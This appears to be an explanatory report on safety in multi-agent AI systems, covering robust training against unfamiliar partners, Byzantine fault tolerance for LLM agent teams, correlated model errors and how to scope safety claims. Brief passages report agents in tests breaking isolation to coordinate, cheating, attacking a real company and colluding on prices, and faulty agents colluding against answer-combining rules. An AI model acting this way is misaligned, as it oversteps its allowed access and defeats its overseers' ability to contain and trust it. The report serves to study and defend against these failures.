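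*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on the I-24 motorway near Nashville, part of a larger experiment with 100 automated vehicles. A camera system, I-24 MOTION, tracked all the traffic on the road. Hayat and colleagues found that one controlled vehicle in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. A motorway is a much more realistic setting, but drivers come and go and traffic can become smoother by itself, so it is harder to know what would have happened without the controlled vehicle.

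Neither result means that every increase in automation will help. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each human driver responds to a change of speed ahead with a change 2 per cent larger, while an automated car passes on only 60 per cent of the change. On a ring with 20 human drivers and one automated car, each lap multiplies a disturbance by

1.02²⁰ × 0.6 = 0.89,

so the wave shrinks. With 21 human drivers, the factor is 1.52 and the wave grows. One automated car in a ring of 40 gives a factor of 1.30, compared with 2.21 if all 40 drivers are human. The wave then grows more slowly but doesn't disappear. With these numbers, the automated share has to be above about 4 per cent to stop the waves.

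Now suppose the automated cars follow closely and brake late, so that each passes on a change 5 per cent larger than the one it receives from the car ahead. Each additional automated car then makes traffic worse. In a ring of 21 cars, a change that passes through every car grows by a factor of 1.52 with no automated cars, 2.03 with ten and 2.79 with 21. The effect of automation therefore depends on both how the automated cars drive and how many there are, and a trial of one company's controller is weak evidence about another's.

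The spacing of the automated cars matters too. A single automated car on a small ring meets every wave once per lap, but automated cars on a motorway would be unevenly spaced. If 5 per cent of the cars in a long lane were automated and randomly positioned, about a quarter of the automated cars would have at least 26 human drivers behind them before the next automated car. With the numbers above, a wave that shrank at one of these cars would be back to its full size by the time it reached the next automated car.

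Smoother traffic should also lead to fewer rear-end collisions, but collisions are too rare to measure in experiments lasting a few minutes. Testing this would require data from many more kilometres of driving, with the share of steady cars recorded.

### AI agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that large numbers of agents that should have been isolated were communicating with each other. This changed the agents' connections and the effective size of their group, but did not clearly change the types of agents in it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, which suggests that contact contributed to the harm. But he points out that the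 agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for the test. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the same agents properly isolated to measure how much the contact contributed.

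## Can agents be trained for mixes nobody has seen?

Developers seldom know which other agents a new agent will meet after its release, but they can prepare it for many possible populations at once. In *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), a developer decides which mixes a design must withstand and picks the design whose worst result across them is best. This collection of mixes is the *uncertainty set*. If h(θ, x) is the harm rate of design θ in mix x, and U is the uncertainty set, the developer looks for

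min_θ max_{x∈U} h(θ, x).

Suppose an agent will deal with agents of types A, B and C, one at a time, and its developer has measured how often two designs fail with each type:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Whole test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test mix | 70% | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| Design 1 fails | 1% | 2% | 30% | 1.86% |
| Design 2 fails | 4% | 5% | 8% | 4.36% |

Design 1 is much better in the test mix, but its failure rate can rise faster when agents change type. The worst change for either design is from type A, which causes the fewest failures, to type C, which causes the most. Each percentage point of the population that moves from A to C adds 0.29 percentage points to design 1's failure rate and 0.04 to design 2's. If ten points move, both designs fail 4.76 per cent of the time. Design 2 is the better choice for a developer who wants protection against a larger change.

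### Which mixes belong in the set?

A developer can include every mix within a fixed distance of the test mix. The example measures distance by *total variation*, the share of the population that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. A similar rule, *contamination*, keeps 90 per cent of the population as it was and lets the other 10 per cent be any mix of A, B and C. Under this rule, the worst case is 4.67 per cent for design 1 and 4.72 per cent for design 2, so design 1 is slightly ahead. The choice between two close designs can therefore depend on how the developer defines distance.

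Another option, *group DRO*, allows any reweighting of the known groups. In the example, the set would include a population made up entirely of type C, where design 1 fails 30 per cent of the time and design 2 fails 8 per cent. Group DRO would therefore select design 2, however unlikely that population is.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. On Waterbirds, the image collection described in the first section, classifiers trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy but reached only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 per cent.

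Group DRO did not improve the worst group's accuracy on the photographs at first. The network was large enough to fit every training picture, so it made almost no training errors even on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on the photographs. Average accuracy fell by 4.1 and 3.0 points compared with ordinary full training. Agents could have the same problem. If an agent has memorised how to handle each of its training partners, it will do well with all of them, and worst-case training will have nothing to improve.

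### Is the worst mix always a single type?

In the example, the worst possible population contains only type C. If the agent fails with type i at a fixed rate f_i, its overall failure rate is the weighted average Σ x_i f_i, which can't be higher than the largest f_i, so the developer only has to check each type separately.

This shortcut can fail when the harm comes from a whole system. Suppose some drivers yield to the left and others to the right. Encounters between drivers with the same habit never go wrong, but mixed encounters go wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a share x of drivers yields to the left, the system's harm rate is 2x(1 − x) × 20 per cent. This is zero when everyone has the same habit, so a developer who tested only uniform populations would find no harm, even though the rate reaches 10 per cent when the population is evenly split.

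The shortcut also fails for a single agent if the other agents behave differently depending on who else is present. One solution is to treat each complete line-up of companions as a separate case. The average result is then a weighted average over line-ups, and the worst case is a single line-up, which may contain several types. But the number of line-ups grows quickly. Seven companions drawn from ten types can form 11,440 line-ups.

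### Robust Markov games

A *Markov game* is a model in which several agents act repeatedly, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions. In a *robust* Markov game, each agent judges a policy by its worst expected reward over an uncertainty set:

V_i(π) = min_{P∈U_i} E_P[total reward of agent i],

where π contains all the agents' policies and P gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The usual goal is an equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its own worst case by changing its policy alone.

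Most earlier work allowed for uncertainty about how the environment responds to a given set of actions, but took the other agents' policies as known. A car trained this way would be prepared for ice but not for unfamiliar drivers. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) define a set of distributions that covers both kinds of uncertainty. They average over the other agents' actions, as in the first section's formula for P(s′ | s, a), and then include every distribution within a distance σ of that average.

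If the other drivers' average action probabilities change by at most σ, they stay within the set, even if nobody has modelled the new drivers. With σ = 0.1, for example, the set covers a new type that makes up a tenth of the drivers a car meets in each situation. It doesn't necessarily cover an unfamiliar partner who stays for a whole game, because that partner may act differently at every step.

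Earlier methods needed data in proportion to the number of joint actions, which was a major obstacle because ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million. Shi and colleagues prove that, with their set, it is enough to have data in proportion to the total number of individual actions, which is 50 in this example. But halving the permitted error then takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the earlier methods.

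*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) also removes the dependence on joint actions for the older kind of set. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) does so for games with very many states. These are proofs about how much data is enough, and they don't measure how well agents perform with unfamiliar agents.

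The best recent evidence of measured gains comes from teams whose members share one reward. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) trained teams to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings, then changed both the climate and the season. They report rewards 10 to 40 per cent higher than those of ordinary teams, but that range describes only the total-variation version of their method, which gained 9, 12 and 43 per cent with three different training methods. The contamination version gained between 4 and 25 per cent. With only five training runs per method, the smaller gains could be due to chance. These tests changed the weather but kept the same partners, so they are only indirect evidence about new mixes of agents.

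### Training against a growing set of opponents

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) build up a collection of opponents during training. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the aim is to find a mixture of policies that no opponent can exploit.

*COvolve* (2026) describes the steps of PSRO, which it uses with policies and environments written by language models. Each player starts with a small library of policies. The program tests every pairing and uses the table of results to choose a mixture of the first player's policies. It then trains a new policy for the second player that does as well as possible against this mixture, adds it to the library and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a library that starts with rock gains paper and then scissors. The best mixture is then a third of each, which no policy can beat on average.

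PSRO had to discover every strategy in that game before it finished. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that this can happen in games of any size if the program chooses its mixture using only the results among policies already in the library. In the games it constructs, the program cannot reach an equilibrium without first adding every strategy, so reaching one in a game with 100 strategies takes at least 99 rounds of training. These games are designed to be difficult, and ordinary games may need far fewer rounds.

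Developers judge progress by how much a new opponent could gain against the mixture. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), they can calculate this exactly only in small games. In larger ones, they must train an opponent and measure its gain. If it gains little, the mixture may be strong, or the opponent may be badly trained. The defended Go programs in an earlier section withstood some known attacks but lost to newly trained attackers.

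PSRO is less suited to co-operation. In the lever game described earlier, the best response to a partner that always pulls the third lever is to pull it too. PSRO then has nothing new to add to its library, so the agent never trains with a partner that pulls a different lever.

### Partners designed to reveal weaknesses

Methods for co-operative tasks need another source of variety. Fictitious Co-Play gets it from different random starting points. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, instead search for partners with whom the agent does much worse than it could. They measure this shortfall as *regret*:

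R(π, p) = V(p, best response to p) − V(p, π),

where V is the team's score, p is the partner and π is the agent's policy. The goal is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all competent partners, meaning partners with whom at least one policy can score well.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent stays fixed while the program trains a new partner to maximise the agent's regret and a second policy to work well with that partner. In the second, the agent trains with partners drawn at random from all those generated so far. The agent's choices depend on what has happened in the game, so it can adapt to different partners.

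A partner can cause regret by sabotaging the agent, which teaches the agent very little. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that stops for the rest of the session if anyone gets too close. It looks competent with a partner who keeps away, but nobody can cook with it once it has stopped. *ROTATE* therefore also rewards partners for staying competent in the situations the agent gets into. In a five-round test game with a sabotage option, a partner trained only to maximise regret over whole games was almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. The *ROTATE* partner almost never chose it.

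The researchers tested their agents on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners for each. *ROTATE* had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the remaining kitchen, where each cook can work alone, the best method trained agents with partners that tried to minimise the score. That method did worst in the foraging game and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, probably because such partners refuse to cooperate.

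When the researchers gave more weight to competence, scores in training rose, but scores with unfamiliar partners were highest at intermediate weights, so the most co-operative training partners weren't the most useful.

These results depend partly on which partners were used in the test. The researchers built them using known training methods and handwritten rules, and Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with those trained in much the same way as its own partners. Different test partners might narrow or widen *ROTATE*'s lead.

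### Changing the mix during training

A developer who already has a varied collection of partners can instead change how often each one appears. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, do this with complete line-ups, which they call scenarios. Their *maximin utility* method looks for

max_π min_β Σ_σ β(σ) U(π, σ),

where β(σ) is the probability of scenario σ and U(π, σ) is the average score of the agents under test. All scenarios start out equally likely. In each round of training, the program raises the probability of scenarios where the agent scores badly and adjusts the agent to do better under the new probabilities. If training finds the exact solution, the agent's average score can't fall below a known minimum, whatever the proportions of those scenarios in use.

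This method cannot choose between designs whose worst cases are equally bad. Suppose the opening example had a type D that made both designs fail 40 per cent of the time. Each would then have a worst case of 40 per cent. *Minimax regret* avoids the problem by picking the design with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a design's failure rate and the lowest rate available with the same type. Both designs have zero regret with type D. Design 1's largest regret is 22 points, with type C, and design 2's is 3 points, with A or B, so minimax regret still selects design 2.

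But calculating regret takes a lot of computation, because the developer needs to know the best possible score in every scenario. In their cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues estimated that score with ten million training steps per scenario, a quarter of the number they allowed for training the agent itself.

They compared the two methods with three simpler ones in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and in a cooking game. *Fictitious play* is related to PSRO but uses the agent's own past versions as partners. The table shows results with the training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and with unfamiliar partners in the cooking game:

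| Training method | Dilemma: average score | Dilemma: worst score | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average score | Cooking: worst score | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| All scenarios equally likely | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
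| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each method did best on the measure it was meant to improve. Compared with equal probabilities, maximin utility raised the worst score from 2 to 3, but lowered the average and nearly doubled the largest regret. Its training concentrated on a partner that always defects, so the agent hardly learned how to respond to co-operation. A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to include some randomly chosen scenarios, as Villin and colleagues did in 5 per cent of the cooking games.

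In the cooking game, both worst-case methods had higher averages as well as higher worst scores. Maximin utility even had a higher average with the training partners (266.9) than the method with equal probabilities (209.7), which directly maximises that average and so had evidently not reached its best possible result. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the probabilities speeds up learning, as a curriculum does. If so, part of the advantage might disappear with longer training. They used only three training runs per method.

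### How far does the protection extend?

Reweighting can't represent a type that was absent from training. In the opening example, no reweighting of A, B and C makes design 2 fail more than 8 per cent of the time, but a new type might make it fail every time. A cautious developer could reserve 10 per cent of the population for an unknown type and assume that it always causes failure. This adds 10 percentage points to both designs' failure rates and leaves the rest of the mix in its original proportions, so design 1 looks better again. Assuming the worst about an unknown type therefore doesn't show which design handles it better.

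Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for unfamiliar partners that resemble the training partners. If, in every state, the differences between a new partner's action probabilities and a known partner's add up to less than ε, the agent's total score changes by less than

½ ε T² r,

where T is the number of steps and r is the largest possible reward per step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε was 0.5, so a new partner's chance of co-operating could differ from a known partner's by up to 25 percentage points. With T = 3 and r = 5, the limit is 11.25 points. The agent's guaranteed minimum of 3 then drops below zero, so the guarantee is worthless, although the measured worst score stayed at 3.00. The limit grows with the square of T, so longer games require much closer resemblance.

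The cooking results suggest that such resemblance is hard to achieve. The unfamiliar partners came from the same training procedure as the familiar ones, with different random seeds, yet the worst score under maximin utility dropped from 225 to 66. Some of the unfamiliar partners may have been worse at cooking, which would account for part of the drop.

Developers can discover types of partner that nobody had thought of by generating new ones. But the search covers only what the simulator can represent, and *ROTATE* deliberately avoids incompetent partners, which an agent may well meet once deployed.

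### The cost of a larger set

Design 2 protects against a large increase in type C, but in the test mix it fails 2.5 percentage points more often than design 1. If the mix never changes, users get these extra failures with no benefit. Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a StarCraft combat game, where they added noise to what the agents observed. As they enlarged the uncertainty set, the team's win rate first rose and then fell, because the agents became too cautious.

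Robust training doesn't always involve a trade-off. Qu and colleagues report that it sometimes improved performance even in the original environment, and the cooking agents trained for bad cases did better on average. These gains probably come from correcting weaknesses in ordinary training. A design that already does as well as possible in the test mix can't improve there by preparing for other mixes.

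Past changes in the population can help a developer decide how large the set should be. The mix of traffic on OpenRouter shifted by almost 30 percentage points when Chinese open-weight models spread. If the mix of agents could change that much, the developer should allow for a shift of that size, and should choose design 2 if the new agents might be of type C.

### A robust agent in a fragile system

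Agents that each prepare for their own worst case can work badly together. Suppose two robots are carrying a table. One walks slowly in case the floor is slippery, and the other hurries in case its grip weakens. Each precaution makes sense alone, but together they may cause the robots to drop the table. Qu and colleagues prove that preparing for separate worst cases can prevent a team from finding its best joint action. Their method identifies the worst case for the whole team and has every agent prepare for it.

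This solution requires one developer to train the whole team. Rival companies have no shared score, and one company's precautions may harm another's users. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin agent had the best worst-case score of the five, but it protected itself mainly by defecting, so a population of such agents would do badly. Two agents that always defect earn 3 points each over three rounds, while two that always co-operate earn 12 each. The 9-point difference equals the maximin agent's largest regret in the table.

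Caution can make every agent better off. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) studies games in which each agent prepares for the worst behaviour within a set around what it expects the others to do. The result is a Nash equilibrium when there is no uncertainty, while under unlimited uncertainty each agent maximises its worst-case payoff. Between these extremes, all the agents often received higher payoffs than in the Nash equilibrium. Whether caution helps a system therefore depends on the game, so a developer has to measure the joint result as well as each agent's own.

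### Can an agent adapt after release?

Developers don't necessarily have to use the same response for every partner. Suppose an agent uses design 1 by default and switches to design 2 whenever it recognises type C. If it always recognises C in time, it fails 1.42 per cent of the time in the test mix and at most 8 per cent in any mix of the three types. This is better than either design alone. If it misses half the type C agents, its failure rate in the test mix rises only slightly, to 1.64 per cent, but its worst case rises to 19 per cent.

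Adaptation also helps when no single action suits every partner. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each choose one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time with either partner. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an agent that remembers the partner's first choice can succeed in all nine remaining rounds, averaging 9.5 successes instead of 5.

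The agent still risks failure in the first round, which is acceptable when it is choosing objects but not when failure means a collision. Partners may also change their behaviour once they notice how the agent responds. For example, a type C partner might imitate type A until the agent has committed to a deal.

The agents in these experiments adapted without changing their policies. An agent that keeps *learning* after release can change its policy, and the change may be harmful, as when Eschenbaum and colleagues' pricing programs went back to colluding.

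## How many faulty agents can a system be built to tolerate?

Robust training changes how one agent behaves. A system's designer can also choose rules for passing messages and combining answers that still work when some agents are faulty. A *faulty agent* is one that fails, errs or acts against the system's purpose, whatever the cause. A guarantee that these rules work covers every mix in a specified range, usually "at most f of the n agents are faulty". This range is an uncertainty set like those in the previous section. Unlike the tipping points described earlier, the limit f follows from the system's rules.

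### Why three agents cannot cope with one fault

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied faults of the worst kind. A faulty participant may do anything, including telling different things to different partners. One participant sends an order to the others. All sound participants must follow the same order, and if the sender is sound, it must be the order that was sent. Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signed messages, this is possible only if

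n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four participants can therefore cope with one fault, seven with two and ten with three.

Suppose agent A reads a water gauge and tells agents B and C whether to open their floodgates, which must move together. B and C then tell each other what A said. B hears "open" from A, but C says A said "close". Either C is faulty and misreported the order, or A is faulty and sent two different orders. If C is faulty, B must open its gate, because A is sound. B has the same information in both cases, so it must also open if A is faulty. In that case, C has heard "close" from A and "open" from B, so by the same reasoning it must close. B and C are then both sound, but their gates move in opposite directions.

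Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each follow the majority of three reports: the order received from A and the orders the other two say they received. If C is faulty, B and D still have two correct reports each. If A is faulty, the other three correctly report the orders they received, so they all count the same three reports and reach the same result.

This limit disappears if agents sign their messages. If nobody can forge A's signature, C cannot misreport A's order, and two contradictory signed orders show that A is faulty. Lamport and colleagues used such signatures in a method that reaches agreement with any number of faulty agents.

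With or without signatures, the theorem does not guarantee a good decision. If A misreads the gauge and sends everyone the same wrong order, all the gates open together at the wrong moment. This satisfies the safety property that the gates move together, but the town may still flood.

It also assumes a fixed list of participants. In open systems, agents can join or create other agents during a task, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They consider a guarantee stated as a share of faulty agents incomplete unless the system also defines who counts as a member. For example, three faulty agents among ten are within the limit, but if each creates one faulty copy, there are six among 13, above the limit of four.

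### Tests with more and more faulty agents

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested teams in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the agents had instructions to answer falsely. The questions and the rule for combining answers stayed the same. These shares lie on both sides of one half, where simple voting breaks down. Suppose five agents vote, sound ones are right 90 per cent of the time independently of each other, and faulty ones are always wrong:

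| Faulty agents among five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% |
| 1 (20%) | 94.8% |
| 2 (40%) | 72.9% |
| 3 (60%) | 0% |
| 4 (80%) | 0% |

A team that still works when 60 or 80 per cent of its agents are faulty must judge answers by something other than how many agents give them. Wu and colleagues propose a system that chooses agents at each step and is trained to favour those whose models generate text with the least uncertainty. This is risky, because a faulty agent can also generate a wrong answer with little uncertainty. In a test modelled on earlier work, with one faulty agent in five, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 12.7 per cent in teams with a fixed structure and by less than 5 per cent in earlier systems that adapt their structure to the task. Wu and colleagues report only a slight fall for their own system.

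*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents still reached consensus on school mathematics problems when up to six were faulty. This is consistent with the Byzantine limit, which allows two faulty agents in a team of seven, because the limit applies to guarantees against every possible fault and the experiment tried only some. An agent can also check a school mathematics problem for itself and ignore six wrong answers, whereas B had no way to check what A told C.

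### Ways of combining answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, compared two methods in teams of seven. Four agents used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and the seventh was adversarial and always claimed to be fully confident. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence that agents report about themselves. In the new method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards up to F of those it scores below its own answer, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the four strong agents before and after the exchange:

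| Questions and network | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all agents connected | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Mathematics, random connections | 80% → 41% | 81% → 77% |
| Common sense, all agents connected | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Common sense, random connections | 83% → 23% | 84% → 78% |

The new method protected the strong agents but did not improve them in these four cases. On mathematics, the weaker agents gained less from it than from CP-WBFT. With all agents connected, they rose from 26 to 34 per cent under the new method and from 23 to 49 per cent under CP-WBFT. There were only 30 common-sense questions, so small differences in those rows mean little.

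Lee and colleagues count the two weaker agents as faulty too, so F is 3 out of 7, more than Byzantine agreement allows. Their guarantee is weaker in return. A sound agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as highly as the lowest-scoring answer from any sound agent, so it can keep a false answer that is persuasive enough to score well. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Otherwise, discarding F neighbours could cut part of the team off from the rest.

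Extra connections help only if they carry information the fault has not reached. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares a chain of agents, a hierarchy, and a flat structure that has an extra direct route for evidence. When a fault corrupted evidence as one agent handed it to another, the flat structure's success rate was 42.3 percentage points higher than the chain's and 41.3 points higher than the hierarchy's. When the fault occurred before the evidence reached the extra route, the success rates differed little.

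A central manager can collect the answers instead. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested this in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Two of the ten agents in one group were faulty and could work together. The faulty agents succeeded in up to 100 per cent of the tasks in a field under some existing rules for combining answers, but in at most 2 per cent under the new rule, SecMAS.

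SecMAS converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar each pair of answers is. If there are m answers and the designer assumes that at most f are faulty, each answer's score is its total similarity to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it. The manager picks the answer with the highest score. With m = 10 and f = 2, an answer must be similar to six others to score well, and two faulty agents can't supply that many.

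The protection failed when the designer assumed one faulty agent (f = 1) and there were two. Wang, Chen and Gong therefore suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten, and they found almost no loss of quality from higher settings. But a higher f weakens the proven guarantee. If every sound answer has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the correct one, the chosen answer's similarity is guaranteed to be at least 0.90 with f = 2, but only 0.75 with f = 4.

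SecMAS can tolerate faults in almost half the group, while Byzantine agreement without signatures tolerates them in less than a third. The limit is higher because every answer goes to one manager, so a faulty agent can't tell different members different things. However, the manager and most of the answers have to be sound. Wang, Chen and Gong's proof assumes that sound agents' answers cluster around the truth. If the sound agents all make the same mistake, SecMAS will select it.

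### Ten copies are not ten checks

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. If both use the same algorithm's ranking, the second firm has to take the second name on the list. If it makes its own assessment, it can often hire its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms' hires can be worse overall when they share an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

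In a team that votes, a shared failure sets a floor on the error rate. Suppose agents vote on whether a payment is fraudulent. In 5 per cent of cases, something about the payment misleads the underlying model and every agent is wrong. In the other cases, each agent errs 10 per cent of the time, independently. The majority of n agents is then wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 M(n),

where M(n) is the chance that most of n independent agents err. A single agent is wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. The table compares this team with one whose members err equally often but always independently:

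| Number of agents | Independent errors | With a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 25 | Under 0.01% | 5.0% |

Adding agents never brings the last column below 5 per cent. Going from nine agents to 25 lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting the shared failure from 5 to 4 per cent of cases would lower it by almost a whole point.

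### How much do different models fail together?

Using several models should lower the floor, but the nine judges in Kohli's experiment came from seven families and were worth only about two independent votes. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula applied to Kohli's judges, three such forecasters are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. Typical correlations among human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3, but the human figures come from other research, and questions with more surprising outcomes would raise the correlation between any group's errors.

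*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Part of this gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but on a question with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7 per cent of the time.

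*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. When one model answers a question repeatedly, its answers scatter around a wrong value. Averaging the answers reduces the scatter but leaves the underlying error. If the underlying errors of 15 models were independent, averaging across the models would shrink them by a factor of √15, or 3.87. On one set of questions the measured factor was 1.00, meaning no improvement. The best result on three other sets was 1.65, where independent errors would have given 2.83. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme values.

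A designer can't assume that models from different developers make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors, as do more accurate models. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right. It is safer to measure shared errors on the intended task.

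### Does mixing models help?

Even a partial reduction in shared errors can be valuable. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's performance on a question as

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is a factor common to all the models, ξ_j is particular to model j, and ρ is the correlation between models. A model errs when Z_j falls below a threshold. In a very large team, the individual parts cancel out and the majority errs only when U is low enough. If each model errs 10 per cent of the time, this formula gives a floor of 7.6 per cent at ρ = 0.8, 3.5 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5 per cent at ρ = 0.25. Models that err 15 per cent of the time at ρ = 0.25 have a floor of 1.9 per cent, so a team of less accurate but more varied models can beat a team of better ones.

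Wang, Chen and Gong found that faulty agents succeeded less often as the number of different models in the team rose from two to eight. But the faulty agents in that test could not see the sound agents' answers and had to guess them. Variety may have helped by making the answers harder to guess. That would not protect a team against a mistake that its models share.

Mixing models can also keep one model's failure within the Byzantine limit. A system of ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, so a defect in a model that runs four of them could exceed the limit. If the designer uses four models and none runs more than three agents, the system can tolerate the failure of any one model, as long as the others don't share the defect.

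The objection to mixing models is that it creates pairings nobody has tested. With one model there is only one kind of pair, but with four there are ten and with eight there are 36, counting pairs of the same model. An untested pairing can do damage. For example, one Qwen3-235B agent in a group of Gemini agents was enough to make the group usually miss its savings target.

This objection is more serious when the agents have to coordinate. Reviewers can each judge a piece of code without seeing the others' verdicts, so a designer can mix models and count the votes. But if vehicles must agree on which way to pull over, their designer would need to test every pairing of models, or have all the models follow one convention and check that it is safe.

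## What should a safety test say about the population it used?

A designer who has tested some models together still has to tell users which populations of agents the result covers. Nobody can check the claim "our purchasing agent is safe", because it doesn't specify a harm, a limit or the other agents involved.

In a hypothetical marketplace, companies' purchasing agents negotiate in pairs and combine their orders to get bulk discounts. Harm occurs when an agent commits its company to spend more than the company has authorised. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how this could happen. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked the limit only when negotiations began, and days later it closes a deal above the new limit.

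The risk depends on the agent's partners. Suppose type A agents settle within minutes, so a limit seldom changes before the deal closes, while type B agents haggle for days. A safety claim for this marketplace could read:

> In at least 95 per cent of 30-day periods, no more than 1 per cent of orders exceed what the buyer's company has authorised. This claim covers marketplaces of 200 purchasing agents, all with the standard instruction. At most 30 per cent are type B (model B, version 1), and the rest are type A (model A, version 3). Agents start with no trading history, meet in random pairs and cannot exchange messages outside a negotiation. The operator simulated 60 periods at each of four type B shares (0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent), and none exceeded the 1 per cent limit. A new test is needed if the marketplace grows, if type B exceeds 30 per cent, if agents gain a new way to communicate,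 or if any agent has a new model, version, instruction or tool.

Sixty clean runs are just enough to support the 95 per cent figure at each mix, by the same calculation as for the 60 randomly drawn partners earlier. The claim also covers shares that the operator did not test, such as 15 per cent, so it assumes that no collapse begins and ends between two tested shares. The claim includes trading history because the same mix can behave differently depending on its history.

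The operator should check how the agents are connected during the test rather than assume they are connected as designed. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Such contact changes the population and means that 60 runs no longer provide 60 independent pieces of evidence.

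Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new software tool is effectively a different agent. Taken literally, this would require a new test of all 240 runs after every small edit to the instruction. They also suggest trying several wordings with the same meaning. If the results hardly differ, the operator has some reason to let the claim cover similar wordings. Otherwise, the claim should give the exact wording tested.

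### How much does a clean record show?

Suppose a trial includes 1,000 negotiations and none leads to overspending. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is the value of p for which

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

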